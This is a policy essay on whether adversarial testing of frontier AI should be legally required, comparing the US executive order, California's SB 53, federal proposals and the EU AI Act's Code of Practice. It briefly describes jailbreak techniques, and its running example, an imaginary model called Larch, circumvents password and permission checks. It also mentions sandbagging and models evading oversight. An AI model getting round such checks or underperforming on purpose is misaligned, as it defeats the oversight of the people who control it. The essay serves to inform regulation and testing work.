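# When Adversarial Testing of AI Should Be Compulsory and When It Should Be Left to the Developer's Judgement of Risk

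## What adversarial testing is and what a law can make compulsory

Adversarial testing is a deliberate attempt, by skilled people or by programs, to make an AI system fail, misbehave or help someone do harm. The aim is to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Most people in the field call it red teaming. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing that looks for weak points in an AI system. Developers of large AI models already do a lot of this testing. Governments disagree about whether to require it or let developers judge the risk of their own products and choose their own tests and controls.

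*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe the security of classified systems. Commercial computer security then adopted the practice, and AI companies followed after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

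*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) breaks a typical exercise into four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, have them try to draw out bad behaviour, then use what they find to fix the system and test later systems. The third step is mostly prompting. A tester might invent an innocent reason for a dangerous question, or hide the request in a long and complicated text.

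### What the testers are looking for

Testers go after three different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

**Dangerous capabilities.** These tests examine what a model could do for someone who meant harm. Testers might take forty people with no laboratory training, let half use the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Researchers call the gap between the groups "uplift", and NIST is accepting comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring it. Testers often switch off the model's safeguards for this, because a refusal would hide what the model can do.

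**The strength of safeguards.** Developers train models to refuse some requests and put filters around the models, and testers try to get past both. NIST (2025) ran a harmless version in a pilot study, where testers tried to coax plot spoilers out of a chatbot that was supposed to withhold them. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. Testers could also win by getting the chatbot to withhold things it was free to tell.

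Some adversarial tests check whether a model tends to misbehave even without an attacker. For example, testers give a model a programming job, tell it to stay out of one folder, and leave the folder's password in a file the model has to read. Then they check whether it opened the folder.

A statute that requires "adversarial testing" without defining it leaves the choice among these open. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes red teams that look for misinformation, graphic images, copied text and discrimination. A developer could test thoroughly for all of those without learning whether its model helps with a nerve agent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a research paper, similarly complains that people now use the term very broadly, so it limits its main discussion to jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

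Majumdar and his co-authors want the term to be wider still. They think testers should start before anyone builds the model, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. That may be good practice, but it would be hard to make a legal duty, because an inspector can check that a test took place much more easily than that a company questioned its own assumptions.

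### Benchmarks, audits and monitoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a tester runs in the same way on every model. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. In an adversarial test, the tester instead changes the approach according to how the model responds.

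Fixed prompts and adversarial testing can produce quite different scores. In the same NIST pilot, annotators scored three applications for risk on a scale up to 10, once on fixed prompts and once on conversations with human attackers. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts and 3.52 under attack, and the spoiler chatbot scored 2.29 and 3.75. But a meal planner scored lower under attack, at 3.74 compared with 6.30 on the fixed prompts. These are example scores from a small pilot, but they are a reason not to assume that adversarial testing always produces the higher risk score.

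Automation makes it harder to distinguish adversarial testing from benchmarking. Programs can now generate thousands of attacks, and a fixed set of attacks that is rerun on every new model is more or less a benchmark. If a law does not define the test, a company could run a purchased script of stock jailbreaks overnight and call it red teaming.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets the relevant standards. An auditor may test the model as part of this, or may do only a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer did what it promised in its safety framework, the published document that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do about bad results. A company with a weak framework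 can therefore do very well in a compliance audit.

Monitoring starts after release and tracks what happens in real use. NIST's *New Report*, from March 2026, divides monitoring into six kinds, including security monitoring, which looks for attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring, which looks for breaches of law or standards. Monitoring finds problems that no tester thought of, though sometimes only after they have hurt somebody.

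### Five things a rule can fix

A legislator considering "mandatory red teaming" has at least five decisions to make, and can leave any of them to the company. People often argue about it as if it were a single yes-or-no choice.

| Decision | If the developer decides | If the law decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a test happens | The company tests when its own risk assessment calls for it | Every model above a stated line gets a test |
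| What the testers examine | Whatever dangers the company thinks relevant | A named danger, such as help with biological weapons, and perhaps a named method |
| Who tests | The company's own staff, or a contractor it likes | A government body or an independent assessor |
| When and how often | At the company's convenience | Before release, after each major update, or every year |
| What follows from the result | The company acts on it or does not | The company must report it, fix the fault, or hold the model back |

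Most proposals in this debate combine these rows. People who favour developer's choice leave nearly everything in the middle column, while those who want tests fixed in law care most about the first two rows. A third camp would have the law decide whether a test happens and who does it, but let the independent assessor choose the method.

Three legal duties are easy to confuse. A *testing duty* requires a company to have a stated kind of test carried out, whatever it thinks of its own risk. A *duty to report* requires it to hand over the results of the tests it has done. A *duty to pass* bars release or use unless the result meets a set standard. None of these duties automatically brings the others with it. For example, a company under only a testing duty could keep the results private, and one under only a duty to report could run no tests and have nothing to send. The duty to pass is by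 far the strictest, and much of the opposition to "mandatory testing" is really opposition to a duty to pass.

### Three kinds of rule

Scholars of regulation had terms for this before the AI debate. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written about high-hazard industries such as pipelines and offshore oil, distinguishes rules that require a means from rules that require a result.

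A *prescriptive* rule requires a specific action, such as installing a certain type of valve. A *performance-based* rule requires a result, such as showing that everyone can get out of the building in a set time. A *management-based* rule requires a process, in which a firm analyses its risks, writes a safety plan, follows it and revises it at intervals. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* studies this last kind in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and describes it as directing firms to plan while leaving them flexible about how they reach the public goal. Under a fourth kind, the general duty or liability rule, a firm answers for the harm itself and decides how to prevent it.

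Suppose a company has trained a model called Larch that is strong at programming but weak in biology. When a permission or password requirement stops Larch from finishing a job, it tends to look for a way around it. Its developers have partly noticed this habit.

Under a prescriptive rule, five outside biologists might have to spend two weeks before release trying to get weapons advice out of the model. The company hires them, they find very little, and Larch goes on sale. An inspector could confirm in an afternoon that the company complied. But nobody has looked at Larch's habit with passwords, because the rule's drafters were thinking about biology.

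A performance-based rule would allow the model to enter a system without permission in no more than one trial in a thousand. The company could meet that limit however it likes, by retraining the model or by containing it, and Larch would stay off the market until it did. This rule would catch the habit, but compliance is hard to measure. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a forbidden response. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that this rate varies from session to session and can mislead when the prompts do not suit the application. A company that picks its own trials can also pick easy ones. A duty to pass therefore probably needs somebody to set the test as well as the score, which adds a large prescriptive element to the rule.

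Under a management-based rule, the company must write down the risks it sees, choose tests and controls to match, keep records and follow its plan. If an engineer writes down the habit with passwords, Larch gets the test it needs, even though no statute had anticipated it. If a manager with a launch date to meet writes "low risk" instead, there is no test, and the company may still have complied. An auditor can establish whether the company followed its plan, but will find it much harder to establish whether the plan was good, which is what much of the dispute over self-assessment is about.

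Risk-based discretion, where an organisation assesses its own risk and chooses its tests accordingly, can still involve a legal duty. The National Academies report points out that management-based rules are also prescriptive, because they require managers to do the analysis. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, is mainly management-based, while the EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk.

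People use these labels loosely, and some professionals call management-based rules "performance-based". It is safer to classify a rule by what a company would have to do to break it.

### The executive order of 2023, and CAISI

The best-known American attempt, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is often misunderstood on this question. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. It covered powerful general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, such as by making chemical or biological weapons easier for non-experts to build, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, so the drafters were concerned with capability. Until officials set better criteria, the threshold was more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on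 biological sequence data.

Companies above that threshold had to give the government information on their training runs, security and red-team results. NIST was to write guidance on the testing. Until it did, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The company also had to describe what it had done to meet its safety objectives.

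IAPP's survey of red-teaming rules described developers as "required to red team their systems" under the order, which is stronger than the order's text. Because of the word "any", a company that had run no such tests had no results to hand over. The clause on NIST's guidance partly supports the stronger reading, since a company can hardly report how its model did in tests based on that guidance without running them. Even so, the reporting section created a duty to provide information, with perhaps the beginnings of a duty to test. It did not say who should test or how often, and it did not make release depend on the outcome.

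A duty to report can still change behaviour, since few companies would want to tell the Commerce Department that they had never checked whether their model helps with biological weapons. But there was little time to see how this duty worked, because President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

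The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, is the federal body that now tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary re-established it under the new name in June 2025. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the government has since begun calling AI "super intelligence". The center's official page is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

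CAISI works by voluntary agreement. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a testing framework that is also voluntary, and NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

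In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

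## The case for letting developers choose their tests

The scholars who argue most carefully for letting developers choose their tests favour management-based rules, which legally require a company to plan for its risks but let it pick the tests. Their main reasons are that developers know their own systems best, test methods go out of date within months, AI products differ too much for one list of tests to suit them all, and a fixed list encourages companies to treat testing as a formality.

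The argument that developers know their own models best is strongest for elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. A model that fails at a task when a tester just asks may succeed once given software tools, better prompts or extra training. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best technique can differ a lot between models, and that a developer's own staff know which ones work on theirs. An official who wrote the procedure into a regulation would probably choose a weaker technique, making the model look safer than it is.

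The official's procedure would also become outdated. Schuett and his co-authors called the testing of frontier models "more art than science" in 2024 and expected very specific requirements to become obsolete quickly. For example, a regulator who listed the known jailbreaks in 2023 would have left out many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic described the next year. This technique fills a long prompt with examples of a model giving forbidden answers.

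Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, mainly emphasise the differences between AI products. A self-driving car can hit somebody, a social media feed can push a teenager towards self-harm, and a hiring program can discriminate. Even when everyone recognises a harm, a blunt rule can fail to prevent it. If a legislature bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban may stop its developers from finding out. Coglianese and Crum accept standard tests for narrow products, such as requiring an AI braking system to pass the same test as any other brakes, but they think such tests are much harder to set for a general-purpose model because people use it for so many things.

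Schuett and his co-authors cite the Volkswagen scandal as an example of box-ticking. The company programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. An AI developer could do something similar almost by accident, by training a model on material that resembles the official test.

### When a plan works better than a rule

According to Coglianese and Lazer, a performance-based rule can work if the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, and a prescriptive rule can work if the industry's firms are similar and their technology changes little. The regulator has the best reason to use a management-based rule, which requires each firm to have a plan, when neither condition holds.

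American meat inspectors, for example, used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect microbes. Since 1996 the Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards in their own plants, set a limit at each point where a hazard can be controlled, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records.

Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well, because nobody can wait to count catastrophes and the technology changes every few months. The speed of change is a better argument for developer choice than the differences between firms. Those differences matter less for frontier models than they do across AI as a whole, because only a few companies build these models and they use broadly similar methods.

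Coglianese and Lazer also ask what firms would do without a mandate, and arrive at four cases.

| Would the firm plan anyway? | Would it carry out the plan anyway? | What the government has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

The third case has a trap in it. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million. Its expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that it discovers a $2 million fix that benefits only the public, and suppose that the regulator would force it to make the fix. The expected gain becomes

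0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the firm would rather not look. The same reasoning applies to red teaming. A developer that must act on whatever its testers find has a reason to send them somewhere unpromising. Coglianese and Lazer think the fourth case is probably the most common, and that a regulator who cannot judge the planning will get plans that minimise the firm's costs.

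The evidence from other industries is encouraging but modest. Massachusetts requires users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, though not to carry them out, and about 80% of facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of their projects. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower toxic air pollution in states with such planning laws, and less foodborne illness after the food rules came in. But in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded that the results were unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

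Coglianese and Crum want to put AI on a "leash", a management-based duty to plan, act, check and correct in a repeated cycle under continuous human oversight. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework follows roughly this cycle, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage, but it is voluntary. Coglianese and Crum would let a regulator make the cycle compulsory and, for tools that have already caused trouble, require firms to submit their plans for approval.

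Coglianese and Crum also say that a regulator could require firms to use red teaming during training. So their approach is compatible with a duty to test, as long as the firm designs the test. They would like outsiders to review the design too. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but could not work out what she was. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

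### Eight questions about rules and principles

Schuett and his co-authors, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, offer a method for deciding how specific a law should be. They place requirements on a scale from general to specific. "AI systems should be safe and secure" would be near the general end, and an order to follow a named test protocol would be near the specific end. Requirements within the same law can sit at different points on the scale and can move along it over time.

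Their first four questions set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be.

| Question | A specific rule suits the case if | A broad principle suits it if |
|---|---|---|
| How well do experts understand the risk? | They can trace how the harm would happen, and they agree | The risk is new or changes quickly |
| Do they know what behaviour would reduce it? | Best practices exist | The right behaviour is unclear or depends on the context |
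| How important is legal certainty? | Companies badly need to know in advance what complies | Other aims, such as reducing risk, matter more |
| Do the companies' incentives match the public interest? | They diverge, and officials cannot supervise closely | They match, or officials can supervise closely |

The other four questions are for deciding whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the details. They are who has the expertise and information, how often the details will need updating and how hard that will be, whose incentives match the law's purpose, and whether the body that delegates the work can supervise the body that does it. A standards body full of industry representatives might update its text readily but still be a poor choice, because its members' incentives might not match the law's purpose.

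Schuett and colleagues conclude that requirements for model evaluations and red teaming should stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards. The most abstract version would require companies to use adequate methods for testing their systems. A slightly fuller one would mention red teaming, list the types of capability to examine, involve independent third parties and make the results count in release decisions. Schuett and colleagues reject the most specific version, which would prescribe a whole testing regime. The middle version contains much of what supporters of compulsory outside assessment want.

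They favour quite specific rules for reporting, however, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

Their advice depends on seven assumptions, which they list:

- Experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- Many safety practices are at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
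- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

The fourth is awkward for anyone defending developer's choice. A company with bad incentives may choose weak tests, but it may also game whatever tests the law prescribes, so the paper concedes that bad incentives don't clearly favour either approach. It proposes close supervision in response. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices, and independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities.

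Schuett and his co-authors expect the law to become more specific as practices settle and regulators learn. They would favour more rules now if policymakers could already specify adequate safety measures, or if people outside the companies could develop them as well as the companies can. Both conditions seem closer to being met than they were in 2024, at least for some dangers. CAISI now evaluates frontier models itself, and NIST has a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps a novice.

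### How California's SB 53 works

California has put part of this approach into law, on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. His veto message objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 follows their recommendations. When he signed SB 53 in September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

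His first objection also applies to SB 53, which likewise covers only the largest models. According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers who use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

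A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

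The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. Several concern testing:

- how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it reviews those assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- how it manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight.

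SB 53 does not contain the words "red teaming" or "adversarial". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company that wrote "we do not use outside testers" might well comply on that point.

The developer of Larch, the imaginary model that looks for ways around passwords, would at least have to write something about models that evade oversight. But the developer would still choose the test and decide what result counts as worrying.

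By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

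A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. If a developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model for two weeks and then gives them three days, it has broken the law, while a rival that promised "appropriate testing" and also allowed three days probably has not. The requirement to publish reasons within 30 days of any material change may keep frameworks from becoming too vague, but a developer can still weaken a promise openly and then comply with the weaker version.

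The penalty is also small. For the smallest company in the "large" class, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and releasing a major model a few weeks early could easily be worth more. Coglianese and Lazer warn that management-based regulation works only if the government can make the expected penalty large enough.

Legislators weakened SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. According to the Assembly Committee, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

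New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on developers' published safety protocols. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually gives them 15 days.

### Trust but verify

The fullest recent defence of the Californian approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. It argues that governments that act before they have enough evidence may entrench rules that do not work, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this by letting the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management, while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it so that public bodies can check their claims. Lawmakers can then draw on the disclosures when they write later laws.

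This is a better argument for SB 53 than the claim that companies know best, because it holds even if the companies are wrong. The public would still learn something from a poor framework. But that requires disclosures good enough to expose the framework as poor, and the law is weak on this point. Officials and the public get summaries, incident reports and whatever employees disclose under the law's whistleblower protections. The Attorney General can sue over false statements, but none of these provisions entitles an official to test a model.

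Singer and colleagues call California's SB 53 a first step. They say the state must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the people and organisations able to test models and check companies' claims. They also say it must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They report that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

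### If developers misjudge the risk

Much of the argument for letting developers choose their tests would hold even if developers misjudged their own risk, whether because they overlooked something or because a launch date made them optimistic. Test methods would still age quickly, and fixed lists would still invite box-ticking. Plans can invite it too, and Coglianese and Crum want audits because firms may produce the required analyses "in the most pro forma manner". Outdated methods and box-ticking are reasons to keep test methods out of the statute book, but they do not count against a law requiring somebody competent to test whether each frontier model helps with biological weapons, by whatever method works that year.

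The claim about knowledge would be only partly true, because Larch's engineers would have the skill to run the right test but not the judgement to choose it. They might be better than anyone else at getting the model to show what it knows about biology, but never think to test it by leaving a password where it could find it.

The weak point in letting developers choose their tests is the company's first assessment of risk, because the thresholds, the number of testers and the safeguards all depend on it. California's penalty would not apply to a company that wrote "low risk" in that assessment and then followed its framework.

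Schuett and colleagues defend a version that would hold up better, because they assume that developers' incentives are bad. They rely instead on regulators being able to judge whether a company's practices are good enough, which they consider much easier than writing those practices. That is plausible for dangers the company has listed, because an official can examine the evidence, but less plausible for dangers nobody has listed.

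A legislature also cannot assume that officials will be competent. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report on the government's meat inspectors by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Every plant had inspectors, but they typically lacked the technical expertise to evaluate the companies' safety plans. California has given AI developers similar freedom to make their own plans but has appointed no inspectors, and its legislature removed the audits that might have done part of the inspectors' job.

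## The case for writing specific tests into law

Supporters of fixed tests object that California lets developers choose their own tests. They want a statute to set the tests and require them of every developer above a stated threshold, however risky the developer thinks its own product is.

In *Check Before Launch*, written for Third Way, a centrist American think tank, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should review the most powerful AI models before the public gets them, as it does with cars, medicines and nuclear technology. A model that failed its review would stay off the market. Sexton accepts that most AI companies cooperate with the voluntary reviews at CAISI, the federal testing body, but objects that they can stop whenever they like.

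He also wants the government to treat developers equally. In June 2026 it effectively suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after another company reported a jailbreak, but it did not do the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. He thinks officials already have a veto over releases and use it without published criteria. With a statute, every company would at least know beforehand what it had to show about its model. This argument might persuade even people who dislike regulation, if they agree that the realistic alternative is improvised intervention rather than none.

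Sexton admits that letting CAISI decide would have drawbacks. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to review a product, while AI companies release new models every few months. A future White House could also abuse the power for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Rivals and promises

Competition can stop companies from testing even when they would like to. Suppose a rival is about to launch at the same time as the developer of Larch, the imaginary model that looks for ways around passwords. Six weeks of thorough testing would save either company $100 million in later trouble. If both test, each loses $50 million in delayed sales. If only one tests, it loses $300 million because the other takes its customers.

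Each company would be $50 million better off testing if the other tested too, but $200 million worse off testing alone. So neither tests unless it can be sure the other will, and a law that binds both can provide that certainty.

Safety promises could work as well as a law if everyone believed them, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks AI companies no longer deserve that trust. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading AI companies have dropped or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years, and no outside rule prevented them. ARI therefore sets minimum conditions for any federal law. One is that every frontier model must undergo testing and red teaming before public release, and its developer must put adequate safeguards around any dangerous capability.

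ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) turns those conditions into a detailed proposal. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and update them regularly, but no update could reduce the public's margin of safety. The statute would list five dangers that every framework must address: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The regulator could add to the list but not shorten it.

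Government examiners would then check whether each developer followed its framework and, separately, whether the framework was good enough. The second check, which has no equivalent in California, would give an official grounds to reject Larch's paperwork if a manager had written only "low risk" next to "autonomy".

But ARI would still let the developer describe how it tests for each danger, including its red teaming, and explain why those techniques are sufficient. The developer would also set the thresholds at which it must act. So the blueprint is mostly a management-based rule with a strict examiner, even though ARI campaigns for mandatory standards. That may be sensible, because test methods go out of date quickly, but it is quite different from listing tests in a statute.

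The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, went further in 2024. It recommended that the developer of an advanced system should have to prove the system suitable for release, and that independent auditors should be able to prohibit the release. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with AI. A model with inconclusive test results could be released if officials had to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer had to prove it safe.

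### Comparing one model with another

Fixed tests should also make results comparable. When every developer designs its own tests, an official who sees that one model resisted 98% of attacks and another 90% cannot tell whether the first model is safer or its testers were worse. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal designed their September 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), partly to address this problem. They want "standardized and classified testing" to produce data on which Congress can base later laws.

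The European Union and China have gone further and put testing requirements into force. The EU's are in its AI Act, with the details in a Code of Practice, and China's are in a national standard for generative AI services. The table compares these texts and the American bill on the five decisions that can be written into any testing rule or left to the company.

| Decision | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | China's standard | S. 2938 |
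|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a test happens | Compulsory for models with "systemic risk" | Expected of public AI services that can shape opinion | Compulsory above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations |
| What the testers examine | Four named dangers and any others the developer identifies, by methods it chooses | 31 named kinds of bad output, with a minimum number of questions on each | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation and other named incidents, by methods the government chooses |
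| Who tests | The developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Normally the company that runs the service | The Department of Energy |
| When and how often | Before release, with lighter checks throughout the model's life | Again after important updates, with new questions every month | No timetable |
| What follows from the result | The developer may release only if it finds the risk acceptable | At least 90% of sampled answers must be clean | The developer receives a report |

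### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under paragraph 1(a), providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. The rest of paragraph 1 requires providers to assess and reduce those risks more generally, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

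Paragraph 1(a) requires a company to attack its model and keep a record, even if the company sincerely believes the model is harmless. But it doesn't specify which dangers to test for, who must do the testing, how many attempts they must make or what score counts as a pass.

The phrase "state of the art" partly answers the objection that legal tests become obsolete. A company that used only jailbreaks from two years ago would fall short of the duty, without legislators having to amend the law. The word "standardised" weakens this answer, because no standard protocol yet exists for the newest attacks. Anyone applying the clause has to decide how much weight to give each term.

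Article 55 leaves that decision to other documents. Until Europe has a harmonised standard, an official technical standard that companies can follow to be presumed compliant, a company may rely on a code of practice. A company that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". So the law makes testing compulsory, but most of the detail is in a code that companies are free not to sign.

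### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the relevant part of the Code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, over nine months. They assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

A company that signs must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment must cover four dangers, however likely the company thinks they are: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Larch's developer could not leave out loss of control. The company's evaluations must also include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which would have a reasonable chance of revealing the password habit.

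The Code is less definite about method. It lists red teaming only as one example, alongside question sets, benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps a novice. But if a company's case for release depends on its safeguards, it has to test them under attack, for instance by jailbreaking the model or retraining it to stop refusing. Testers must get at least as much capability out of the model as the relevant criminals could. They must also guard against *sandbagging*, where a model performs badly on purpose during a test.

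The Code is more specific about what the testers need:

- relevant qualifications, such as a PhD or three years of work in the field
- access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as a suitable period for most dangers and methods
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help to run tests again and fix faults in them.

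These conditions would rule out running a purchased script of stock jailbreaks overnight. Their effect would be close to that of a fixed test, and they will probably stay useful longer than a list of attacks, since testers will need time and access whatever technique they use.

Independent outsiders must evaluate the model too, with two exceptions.

The Code exempts a model from outside testing if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question, and know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or minor differences. The older model can be one that the company released before the Code appeared, provided the company knows it well and has no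 reason to think its risks unacceptable. A model that outsiders never tested could therefore exempt its successor from outside testing. The exemption should matter little for flagship models, because companies release them for their higher scores.

One exception applies when a company cannot find qualified outside evaluators. The company must have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter more for the newest frontier models, which few outsiders have the skills to test. The company also makes the first judgement about who counts as qualified.

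Outside scrutiny continues after release. Unless the model is similarly safe, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with few safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

The Code also contains a kind of duty to pass the tests. A company may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it writes itself. For each of the four named dangers, it must define measurable levels of capability, decide what it will do at each level, and leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. It must then justify all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the Office can object.

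### Fines, recalls and the AI Omnibus

The AI Office could not formally enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and order a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

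For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, because that exceeds €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

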